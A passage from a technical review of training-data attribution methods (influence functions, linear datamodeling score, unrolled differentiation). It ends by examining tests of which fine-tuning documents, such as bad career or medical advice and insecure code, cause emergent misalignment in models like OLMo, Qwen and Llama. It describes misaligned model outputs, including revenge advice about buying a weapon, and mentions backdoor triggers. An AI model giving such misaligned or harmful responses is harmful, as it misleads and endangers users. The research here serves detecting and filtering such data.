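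Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, avoid the new inverse with a series. When S supplies less than all of the curvature in every direction,

(H − H_S)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹H_S H⁻¹ + H⁻¹H_S H⁻¹H_S H⁻¹ + …

Keeping only H⁻¹ gives the first-order prediction. Basu and colleagues in effect also keep the next term, which accounts for interactions among the documents in S. They also reweight the remaining documents so the weights still sum to one, which changes the coefficients. The extra term improved their estimates in logistic regression, especially for large groups and groups from a single class.

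For a small neural network, though, neither version correlated significantly with retraining. Heo and colleagues also found the correction unstable. They argue that a neural network's trained parameters need not change smoothly with the documents' weights, so a second derivative with respect to those weights may mean little.

Basu and colleagues also used their formula to search for influential groups by treating the choice of documents as a quadratic optimization problem. The groups they found scored higher than groups of top-ranked examples, but they computed those scores with the same second-order formula. Retraining without each group would have been a stronger check.

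*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) estimates the effect of removing document i with its own Newton step, (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ, and still adds these steps to estimate the effect of removing a set. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence score by 1 − hᵢ. The division can change the ranking because it scales up the scores of high-leverage documents more. *Newfluence* is another approximation meant for models with many parameters relative to the number of examples.

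Rescaling corrects each document's estimated effect for the curvature lost by removing that document, but not for the curvature lost by removing the others. The theorem behind it assumes that different documents' gradients and curvature barely overlap, which fits near-copies poorly. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaling only on logistic regression, with removals of up to 5% of the data. For a language model, even the individual corrections may take a lot of compute, because one document's contribution to the curvature is usually more complicated than in logistic regression.

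Researchers can also remove documents in batches, retraining and re-scoring after each one. Then the scores of the remaining documents can rise once their near-copies are gone. After five of the ten copies in the ridge example are gone, the predicted effect of removing another rises from 0.008 to 0.028. These are the drops in θ that each method predicts there:

| Copies removed | First-order | Second-order series | Rescaled | Re-scored after every removal | Actual |
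|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.091 | 0.558 | 0.909 |

All the repairs help a little with five copies. With ten, the second-order series recovers only 17% of the true drop, and the series would need 25 terms to come within 10% of it. Re-scoring does much better, and combining it with rescaling would give the exact drop here, because each step would predict a single removal exactly. In practice, re-scoring after every removal would require thousands of training runs, and re-scoring in larger batches recovers less of the drop. For example, two batches of five would predict a drop of 0.180.

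Hu and colleagues tested re-scoring on a regression task and two classification tasks, one of them with a small neural network. For every number of removals they tried, re-scoring found a set with more influence than the set chosen from a single ranking. They also prove that re-scoring finds the best pair in their cancellation setting, provided that the most influential single example belongs to that pair. Without that condition, it can remove the wrong example first and never correct the mistake. In the example with A and A′, re-scoring removes B first. C still has a larger effect than either copy, so re-scoring removes C next and ends with the same inferior pair.

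Choi and colleagues use an intermediate method to predict the effect of removing an already chosen set. They split the set into two clusters, keep the direction in which removing each cluster would move the parameters, and rescale the two moves using the curvature of the removed examples. This made the predicted sizes more accurate on all three of their models, but they measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the result does not account for the gaps between the PBRF and retraining.

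Re-scoring in batches is probably the easiest of these repairs to adopt in a removal test on a language model. A test with budgets of 2.5%, 10% and 20% already trains a model at each budget, and researchers could use the model from one budget to choose the documents for the next. They would still need to average the scores over several seeds. The experiment would also test the whole procedure of repeated scoring and removal, so a success would not show that the original ranking was right.

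## How well first-order predictions match retraining

A first-order prediction can be useful even if it is many times too small. Someone choosing between two datasets only needs to know which one contributes more to a behavior, and someone deleting 500 documents needs a set that affects the behavior more than 500 random ones would. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Size, order and selection

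Suppose that removing three sets of documents lowers the measurement function f by 2, 4 and 8, and a method predicts drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The method ranks the sets correctly, but each predicted drop is a tenth of the true one. If the true drops are instead 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 and the method predicts 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, it ranks the sets in reverse order, although each prediction is within 4% of the true drop.

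A method can succeed at selection, which means finding a set whose removal matters more than removing a random set, even if its predictions are poor for most of the data. Suppose 50 of 10,000 documents each raise f by 1, the others have small effects of either sign with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all the effects are additive. A method scores the 50 correctly and gives the rest random scores with the same standard deviation as their true effects. Deleting its 50 top-ranked documents lowers f by 50, while deleting 50 random ones lowers it by about 0.25 on average. Yet across random subsets of the data, the method's predictions have a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true values of f, because the 9,950 small effects together contribute about eight times as much variance as the 50 large ones.

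### Groups removed from logistic regression

In 2019, Koh and colleagues ran the first large test of whether influence functions can predict the effect of removing groups of training examples. They used logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has a unique minimum, so the assumptions used to derive influence functions hold. Their five datasets had between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples and covered tasks such as spam detection and predicting hospital readmission.

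For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group in turn. They tried to make the first-order approximation fail by choosing examples that would act together. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of examples with similar features or gradients, and some contained the examples with the largest positive or negative influence on a test example. Other groups were drawn at random, either from one class or from the whole dataset.

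First-order predictions ranked the effects of removal very well. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 on every dataset, whether the outcome was the prediction on a test example, the loss on it, or the loss on the removed examples themselves. The predicted sizes were often far off, and were usually too small except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A Newton step, which accounts for the change in curvature when examples are removed, came close to the retrained result on most datasets, so ignoring that change explains most of the shortfall.

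Some of the agreement in order probably comes from the differences in group size. Removing 25% of the data usually has a larger effect than removing 0.25%, and the predicted effect is usually larger too because it is a sum over more examples. The test would have been harder if every group had been the same size. Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups, each consisting of the examples one crowdworker had written for a dataset of sentence pairs. For these groups, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

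In theory, ranking groups by predicted effect can go badly wrong, because the first-order prediction can underestimate some groups' effects by a larger factor than others'. In the earlier ridge example, removing all ten copies has an effect of 0.909, 11 times the predicted 0.083. Another set with a predicted effect of 0.2 that supplies only 10% of the curvature in its direction would have an actual effect of about 0.22. The prediction ranks this set above the ten copies, although its actual effect is about a quarter of theirs.

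For copies of a single example, the factor can be at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. A strong penalty therefore keeps the order intact, and in the experiments the correlation rose with λ. But Koh and colleagues mostly used weak penalties and still saw no large reorderings, although the theory allows them under weak penalties. They could not explain why the order changed so little on real data, and they left open whether the same would be true for neural networks.

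### The linear datamodeling score

Later work on neural networks mostly uses random subsets of equal size, which removes the help that predictions get from differences in size. Researchers draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, retrain on each and measure f. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the documents it keeps:

g(S) = Σ_{i in S} sᵢ

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the M predictions and the M measured values. Without ties, it is

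LDS = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / [M(M² − 1)]

where dⱼ is the difference between subset j's rank by prediction and its rank by measurement.

Suppose four documents a, b, c and d have scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1, f is the mean log-likelihood of some example responses, and retraining on four subsets of two documents gives these results:

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | f after retraining | Actual rank |
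|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 9 | 1 | −1.10 | 1 |
| a, d | 7 | 2 | −1.25 | 3 |
| b, c | 5 | 3 | −1.20 | 2 |
| c, d | 3 | 4 | −1.40 | 4 |

Two subsets are each one rank out of place, so Σd² = 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.8, because the LDS depends only on the order of the scores. Four subsets are also far too few, since a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

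The experiments in *TRAK* (2023) use 100 subsets, train five models on each and average their outputs before calculating the correlation. The averaging matters because retraining noise limits the score that even a perfect method can get. If V is the variance of the true outcome between subsets and W is the variance between training runs on the same subset, the highest correlation possible with R runs per subset is about

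√[V / (V + W/R)]

Random variation between retraining runs limits the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that even a perfect attribution method can reach. If the standard deviation between runs on the same subset is twice the standard deviation between subsets, the limit is about 0.45 with one run per subset and 0.75 with the average of five. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore come from a nearly perfect method tested with one run per subset or a poor method tested with five.

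### Random halves and the top of a ranking

Many evaluations use random subsets with half of the data. This is an easier test of a first-order prediction than deleting the top of a ranking, because leaving out a random half removes about half of the curvature in every direction. The prediction is then too small by a factor of about two for every subset, and a shared factor does not change the order of the subsets. Deleting the top-ranked documents can instead remove most of the curvature in one direction and little in others.

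Suppose the ten copies in the ridge example belong to a large dataset in which no other document affects θ. With c copies left, θ is c/(c + 1). Both θ and the sum of scores rise with c, so the LDS is a perfect 1. Yet the same scores predict only an eleventh of the drop in θ from deleting all ten copies. A random half usually keeps between three and seven copies and deletes all ten only about once in a thousand draws, whereas a removal test based on the ranking deletes all ten at its first budget of ten or more documents.

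Random subsets are also a harder test because their effects are small and similar, so noise obscures the order more easily, and because errors in the scores of ordinary documents matter as much as errors in the scores of top-ranked ones. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if effects add up exactly, the ordinary (not rank-based) correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true scores of single documents. An LDS therefore describes the whole ranking, including the lower-ranked documents that a removal test leaves in place.

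### Removal curves on language models

Two papers from 2026 deleted the top of a ranking and retrained small language models. Both measured loss.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* is mainly about reducing gradient storage. Its method compresses each document's gradient to one bit per coordinate so that researchers can reuse the stored gradients for new questions. The paper tests this method on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text cut into 512-token blocks. It ranks the blocks by their total influence on 50 validation blocks, deletes the top 50 to 300, and retrains from the original GPT-2 with five seeds, alongside the random control described earlier. It measures the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

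Deleting the blocks chosen by the one-bit method raised perplexity more than deleting those chosen by rival compression methods. The one-bit method also had a higher LDS on random halves, even when the rivals used 16 times as much storage per document. So the same method did better on both order and selection. But perplexity was measured on the same 50 blocks used to produce the ranking, so a method that finds documents useful for those passages would do well even if its ranking did not carry over to other text.

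In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a generated text back to training documents using two copies of the trained model. They train one copy for ten steps to raise the probability of the text and the other for ten steps to lower it. A training document ranks high if its loss differs greatly between the two copies.

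The removal test used GPT-2-style models trained on about 2 million tokens of literary text. For each of four generated sentences, the top 20, 50 or 100 training blocks (0.1% to 0.6% of the data) were deleted and the model was retrained from scratch. The loss on the sentences was higher after deleting the blocks chosen by the paper's method than after deleting those chosen by BM25, an embedding search or the gradient method TrackStar.

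This comparison leaves out random removal, so it shows which ranking did best but not how much better any of them did than random removal. With only four sentences, one unusual sentence could also dominate the average. The blocks overlap by half, so most of the text in a deleted block also appears in its neighbors. Unless those neighbors also rank near the top, the model still trains on that text, and the test understates its contribution.

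Berdoz and colleagues included random documents in a quicker test, which takes one training step on the top-ranked documents and measures how much the probability of the generated text changes in either direction. This test is closer to a very short top-k training test than to a removal test. With 20 documents, the average change on the literary texts was 471% for their method, 104% for BM25 and 43% for random documents. On Wikipedia, the figures were 77%, 68% and 9%. Since random documents also changed the probability, comparing the method's results with zero would have exaggerated its effect.

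### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling does without the assumption that training has reached a minimum, by following a document's effect through the actual training steps. If document i appears once, at step k, in a batch of B documents, giving it extra weight ε shifts the parameters by −ε(η/B)gₖ, where η is the step size and gₖ is the document's gradient at that step. Every later step t multiplies the shift by I − ηHₜ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's batch loss. After T steps,

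dθ/dε = −(η/B) (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1}) gₖ

Later training shrinks shifts much more in directions of high curvature than in flat ones. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, 100 later steps shrink a shift to 0.003% of its original size in a direction with curvature 1, but only to 99% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

Exact unrolling requires storing every intermediate state of training, and by 2024 no one had applied it to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which approximates unrolling by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It therefore needs only a few saved checkpoints. With the six used in the paper, it takes about six times as much compute as influence functions.

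The formula for a single segment of K steps shows what early stopping changes. In a direction with curvature σ, an influence function multiplies a document's gradient by 1/σ. SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With step size η = 0.1, K = 100 training steps and curvature σ = 0.01, the multiplier is 100 for the influence function and 9.5 for SOURCE. The influence function greatly overstates the shift because a short run can't move the parameters far in a flat direction. Adding 1/(ηK) to the curvature lowers the influence function's multiplier to 9.1, close to SOURCE's. The step size and length of training therefore give a natural value for the constant that Grosse and colleagues add to the diagonal.

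Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with other methods on models of up to 120 million parameters, retraining up to 100 times on each subset to average out noise. SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. In a test of selection, it was also better at finding training examples whose removal made a classifier misclassify a test example.

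MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly by working backwards through the training run and recomputing intermediate states from a few saved ones. When they deleted a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

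These scores come from a favorable setting, because Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialization and data order, so no retraining noise limits the correlation. The older methods are designed to predict the average over training runs, so comparing them with one particular run puts them at a disadvantage. MAGIC also became less accurate with larger removals. Because its derivative is exact, its remaining error comes from adding up separate effects, and every method that sums fixed scores has this error too.

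How soon that error matters depends on the model and data. Chen and colleagues tested MAGIC with 300 retrained models per removal size. On an image classifier, the LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 at both sizes. The removals were random, so the scores do not measure how well MAGIC predicts the effect of deleting its own top-ranked documents.

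The main obstacle is compute. Each backward pass through training (a replay) takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and attributing 500 outputs takes 500 replays. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate all 500 attributions from fewer replays. With 100 replays, their best method reached an LDS of 0.45 on the images and 0.55 on the stories when 1% of the data was removed, roughly half the scores from all 500 replays.

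This obstacle is smaller for a behavior than for individual outputs. As Chen and colleagues point out, one replay can differentiate any weighted sum of outputs. The mean log-likelihood of 300 example responses is such a sum, so it needs only one replay instead of 300. For a LoRA fine-tuning run on a few thousand documents, one replay takes little compute compared with the 120 training runs of the removal test described earlier, though averaging over seeds requires a replay for each seed.

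For pretraining, even one replay takes several times the compute of an already large training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), the source of MAGIC's algorithm, applies it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. The training procedure also has to be smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred steps of ordinary training is usually enough, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

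### The case against influence functions in language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and compared three gradient-based methods with ranking examples by the similarity of the model's hidden states. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. When half of the examples were harmful, the gradient methods succeeded at least 92% of the time on Llama 2. When 8% of the examples were harmful, the gradient methods succeeded at most 7% of the time, while hidden-state similarity still succeeded 98% of the time. The gradient methods also did much worse at finding examples with the same backdoor trigger (a phrase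 that sets off harmful behavior) when there were several triggers.

The first of Li and colleagues' three reasons is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that with LoRA the Hessian has low rank, so after adding the constant λ to its diagonal, the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction does almost nothing. This fits their results, in which methods with and without the correction scored about the same. But low rank is not enough, because λ must also be large compared with the curvature in the directions that matter. In a direction with curvature 1 and λ = 0.1, for example, the true multiplier is 0.91, while the identity approximation gives 10.

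Their second reason is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradient methods' accuracy was unstable from one checkpoint to the next. Unrolling addresses this problem because it does not assume convergence.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters equally far, but the share of harmful requests it complied with changed by 0.2 percentage points with the harmless data and 91 with the harmful data, so distance is a poor guide to behavior. An influence score, however, multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of f, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of f, which may not track the behavior either.

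Most of these experiments test whether a method retrieves the examples that the researchers expected to matter, not whether deleting those examples changes the model. The two tests can give different results. Jiao and colleagues found that hidden-state similarity identified unsafe examples almost perfectly, but LESS chose better ones to delete. Li and colleagues did train on the selected examples in one set of experiments. The examples chosen by similarity gave better models on two tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the third. Influence scores are not well suited to this kind of top-k training test.

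Later results suggest that the poor predictions came more from the approximations than from the first-order approach itself. MAGIC also makes first-order predictions, and it scored 0.97 on a LoRA-tuned language model, the setting in which Li and colleagues found that methods using less compute performed poorly. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues averaged scores over all layers by default. They added noise to the training data for language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retrained, with ten seeds per configuration. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than those from the embedding layers that earlier work had recommended, and combining layers by rank or by vote often beat averaging. However, they measured classification accuracy, so their results support using influence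 scores to find noisy labels more clearly than using them to explain what a model writes.

In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, EK-FAC did no better than guessing on Gemma, yet it is the method most researchers have the compute to run on large models.

### From loss to judged behavior

Nearly all the agreement described here concerns loss or a closely related quantity, such as perplexity or the probability of a given answer. Koh and colleagues predicted the outputs and losses of small classifiers, the MAGIC experiments predicted losses on test examples, and both removal curves on language models used the loss on fixed text. None of these experiments had a judge score responses sampled from the retrained models. Good predictions of loss make it plausible that a ranking is also informative about a behavior rate, but the measurement function can change as predicted without any change in the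 rate. Luo and colleagues also found that giving top-ranked documents more weight did not produce the expected response, although a small increase in weight is what an influence score describes most directly.

Loss is popular partly because it is much less noisy than a behavior rate. For a rate measured on 440 responses, the standard deviation between runs was given earlier as 4.7 points, including sampling error. Suppose the true rate varies between random halves of the data with a standard deviation of 2 points. This may be generous, since Paulo and colleagues found that deleting a random 20% of the bad advice barely changed the misalignment rate. With one run per subset, a perfect method could then reach an LDS of only about 0.39. With 12 runs per subset the limit rises to 0.83, but 100 subsets would take 1,200 training runs. Deleting the top-ranked documents takes far fewer runs, provided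 that the deletion changes the rate by more than a few points.

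## Tests on datasets that cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a favorable test for an attribution method because the behavior is rare before fine-tuning and its cause is known. After Paulo and colleagues trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on a few thousand examples of bad advice, it gave misaligned responses more than 40% of the time. Such datasets are also good positive controls, and filtering worked on the one in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

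The bad advice comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Paulo and colleagues note that training on harmless versions of the data does not cause comparable misalignment, so fine-tuning in general is not the cause. However, the wrong answers may only have amplified a persona that formed during pretraining, an account that Vetter and colleagues set out to investigate. Removal tests on the fine-tuning data therefore show what brings out the behavior, but not necessarily where it originated.

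The mix of documents in a dataset affects what a test can show. If every document is harmful, a method can succeed only by working out which ones contribute most to the misalignment. If half of them are harmless, it can also succeed by telling harmful documents from harmless ones.

### Removing bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and ranked them by influence with EK-FAC. They then removed the top or bottom 20% and retrained. For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard. Each condition had 12 runs, with 440 responses from each. The misalignment rates were approximately:

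| Documents removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% | 45% |
| Top 20% | 40% | no significant change |
| Bottom 20% | almost 55% | 47% |

The influence ranking passes the test in both directions, and random removal has almost no effect. Under the noise assumptions used earlier, the five-point drop is only about 2.6 standard errors, but the gap of almost 15 points between the two ends of the ranking is nearly 8 standard errors. Paulo and colleagues found similar gaps with bad advice about cars and education. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, so correcting for curvature added little.

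Deleting the fifth of the documents with the highest influence scores lowered the 45% rate by five percentage points. This is a smaller safety improvement than the nine points expected from deleting any fifth if every document contributed equally and the effects added up.

### Training on parts of the ranking

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only the top or bottom of the ranking. A single pass over 1% of the examples was too short to cause much misalignment. With 5% of the examples, one selection produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another produced only about 20%. Adding more documents lowered the rate, but with 20% of the examples, the gap between the most and least influential documents was still noticeable.

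A model trained only on low-ranked documents still gives misaligned responses much more often than the original model does, so these documents are harmful too.

In the test with ten equal slices, the top slice produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the data did, and the bottom slice a rate about 20 points lower. The rate also declined through the middle of the ranking, though not at every step, so the scores are informative about ordinary documents too.

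These results suggest how removing harmful documents can make a model more harmful. A random 5% already produces the full effect, so beyond that point the rate depends on the average strength of the bad advice and hardly on its amount. If the rate after training on several slices is the average of their separate rates, and these rise evenly from 20 points below the random baseline to 20 points above it, then removing the top two slices lowers the rate by about 4.4 points. Removing the bottom two raises it by the same amount, because weak documents no longer dilute the stronger ones. The observed changes were about −5 and almost +10 points, so these assumptions explain the drop well but only about half of the rise.

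WildGuard did better in these training tests than in the removal test, where it was nearly useless for deciding which career advice to delete. Its slices also differed in the expected order, although mostly by less than with influence scores. Judged by the slices alone, the classifier would have looked like a reasonable substitute for an influence ranking.

### Detecting bad documents and predicting their effect

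WildGuard may have had difficulty because the dataset contained no good advice to compare with the bad. To check this, Paulo and colleagues trained on an even mix of good and bad advice. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad document scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.917.

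Deleting documents by WildGuard score now changed the misalignment rate about as much as deleting them by EK-FAC influence. EK-FAC was still slightly better in both directions, even though it was much worse at identifying bad advice.

The removal budget partly explains this result. Half of the documents were bad, but the test removed only a fifth of them all. Of the documents at either end of the EK-FAC ranking, 96% were on the correct side, compared with 100% for WildGuard. In a mixture of 1,000 documents, removing 200 by EK-FAC score would eliminate 192 bad ones, compared with 200 for WildGuard. Most of EK-FAC's mistakes are closer to the middle of the ranking, where the test removes nothing.

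The AUC also ignores how the bad documents are ordered among themselves, although that order determines which 200 of the 500 the test deletes. Suppose that removing four bad documents would lower the rate by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, that removing four good documents would have no effect, and that effects add up. A classifier that ranked all the bad documents above the good ones, but put the weakest first, would have a perfect AUC of 1, but removing its top two documents would lower the rate by only 3 points. A method that ranked the two strongest bad documents first, then a good one, then the two weaker bad ones would have an AUC of 0.875, but removing its top two would lower the rate by 7 points.

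Deleting more documents would favor the classifier. If the scores of good and bad documents follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.917 means that deleting the top half of the ranking would miss about 16% of the bad documents. WildGuard would miss fewer than 1%. Detection should therefore matter most to a developer who can delete everything that looks harmful. Predicting the effect of each document matters more when the developer can delete only some of the harmful-looking documents, or when all the documents look equally bad.

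Reddy and colleagues tested detection in a harder case, where the documents contain no advice. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code had given harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored each of those examples, and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the harmful answers. The AUC for separating insecure from secure code was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. With gradients from the same models before fine-tuning, it was 0.431 and 0.552, so the link between insecure code and harmful answers appeared mainly after the models had become misaligned.

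This experiment involved no retraining. Qwen's top-ranked code might still be worth removing despite the low AUC. Even a perfect AUC would not have shown which insecure examples mattered most.

### Rankings from other models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, using gradient cosine similarity to save compute. On every model, removing the top 20% of documents gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the bottom 20%. This gap was sometimes smaller than OLMo's, but for most models it was larger than the gap from WildGuard's ranking.

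Rankings of documents by influence often differed between models. Most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and some correlations were negative on career and education advice. Rankings from different seeds of the same model were much more similar, so training randomness accounts for only part of the difference between models.

Retraining gave similar results. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was usually weaker than with OLMo's own scores. Filtering also generally affected Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B most when it used their own rankings. Scores from a model in the same family had no clear advantage over scores from another family.

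In Reddy and colleagues' detection test, transfer between Mistral and Qwen worked in only one direction. Mistral's gradients separated the two kinds of code almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, with an AUC of 0.832. Qwen's gradients with Mistral's answers gave an AUC of 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

Models differ in how they respond to the bad advice, which limits how well any ranking based on content alone can do. WildGuard, for example, ranks the advice the same way for every model.

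### What the influential advice has in common

The most influential career advice is often absurd, such as telling a digital strategist to avoid courses and post randomly on social media, or telling a software developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. The least influential answers are closer to mediocre advice, such as a beginners' course for an engineer with 14 years of experience, or practicing sales pitches with friends.

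Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate qualities of the training documents, and two of these, wrongness and overconfidence, correlated moderately with influence. But choosing documents by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by EK-FAC score, so the ratings did not capture everything about a document that affects that rate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong answers than on obviously wrong ones. It compared whole datasets, whereas Paulo and colleagues compared documents within a dataset, so both findings could be right.

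In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the probability of each token in the answers. They then fine-tuned a fresh Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the same text but excluded from the loss the 40% of tokens with the largest increases, so the model read those tokens without learning to produce them. Its misalignment rate was 0.4%, compared with 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% after excluding a random 40%. For a small Qwen model, the corresponding rates were 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4%.

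In Llama, the high-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many expressions of certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly". This fits the correlation with overconfidence. In Qwen, most of the pattern disappeared once Masud and Parvez controlled for how predictable the tokens were.

Excluding tokens may work better than deleting documents because it weakens the same signal in every document. But excluding the top 40% of tokens also removes most of what fine-tuning would have taught. The top 10% accounted for half of the total gain in log-probability, so the top 40% must have accounted for at least two-thirds. The Llama model's perplexity on held-out bad advice was about twice as high as after ordinary fine-tuning, which also suggests that it had learned less. Masud and Parvez trained only one model per condition, and they acknowledge that the random control removed less of the loss.

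Weaker learning complicates the document rankings too, because the least influential documents are also worse at teaching the narrow habit of giving bad career advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none achieved better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also found that misalignment appears more readily when a model has learned the target behavior more reliably.

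If weaker learning is the explanation, the influence ranking still makes correct predictions, but it explains less about why training on bad career advice affects how a model answers someone with a pan of burning oil. One could test this explanation by training longer on the low-ranked documents, until the model gives bad career advice as often as one trained on the full dataset, and then measuring the broader misalignment rate again.

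### Influence on a concept direction

As their measurement function, Kowal and colleagues replace the usual log-likelihood of example responses with the strength of a concept inside the model:

f(θ) = vᵀ a(x; θ)

Here a(x; θ) denotes the model's activations at one layer for a test example x, and v is a direction for a trait such as evil. The resulting score is called Concept Influence. The rest of the influence formula, including the inverse Hessian, stays the same.

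Kowal and colleagues show how simpler projection scores follow from this formula. Let Jₓ and Jᵢ be the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, for the test example and training document i. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

−vᵀ Jₓ Jᵢᵀ ∇ₐℓᵢ

where ∇ₐℓᵢ is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. Replacing Jₓ Jᵢᵀ with the identity too leaves −vᵀ∇ₐℓᵢ, which is positive if moving the activations along v would make the training response more likely. Approximating that movement by the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response gives the projection difference described earlier. Dropping the model's own response gives an even simpler score, the vector filter:

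vᵀ a(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The approximations need much less compute. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 seconds with the projection difference, compared with just under 20 minutes each for ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence.

The product Jₓ Jᵢᵀ describes how a training step on document i would change the activations on the test example. Treating it as the identity assumes that the change carries over unchanged from one text to the other. This assumption is more plausible when both texts contain harmful advice than when one is a mistaken calculation and the other is a question about revenge.

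### Removal tests on half-harmless data

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They then removed different shares of the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained the models. A judge scored the models' responses for evil or sycophancy.

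For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. The projections often matched ordinary influence functions but were less reliable on the math mistakes, where the training data looks least like the behavior. For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence and the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, and the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped here because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods based on a concept direction.

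The consistent pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. Kowal and colleagues don't state how many training runs each score represents, and they mention error bars only for a later experiment on ordinary chat data. The insecure code dataset also left little room to lower the evil score, since training Qwen on all of it gave a score of only about 1 out of 100.

Changing the measurement function changed the rankings considerably. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only about 0.4 on most datasets, although both methods used gradients and EK-FAC. Concept Influence usually agreed more closely with the two projections, which also use the direction v but no parameter gradients.

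In one example that suggests why, a fine-tuned Qwen model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training documents by sparse autoencoder features to see which topics had influenced the answer. Ordinary influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence picked out slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, with most of that influence coming from harmful documents.

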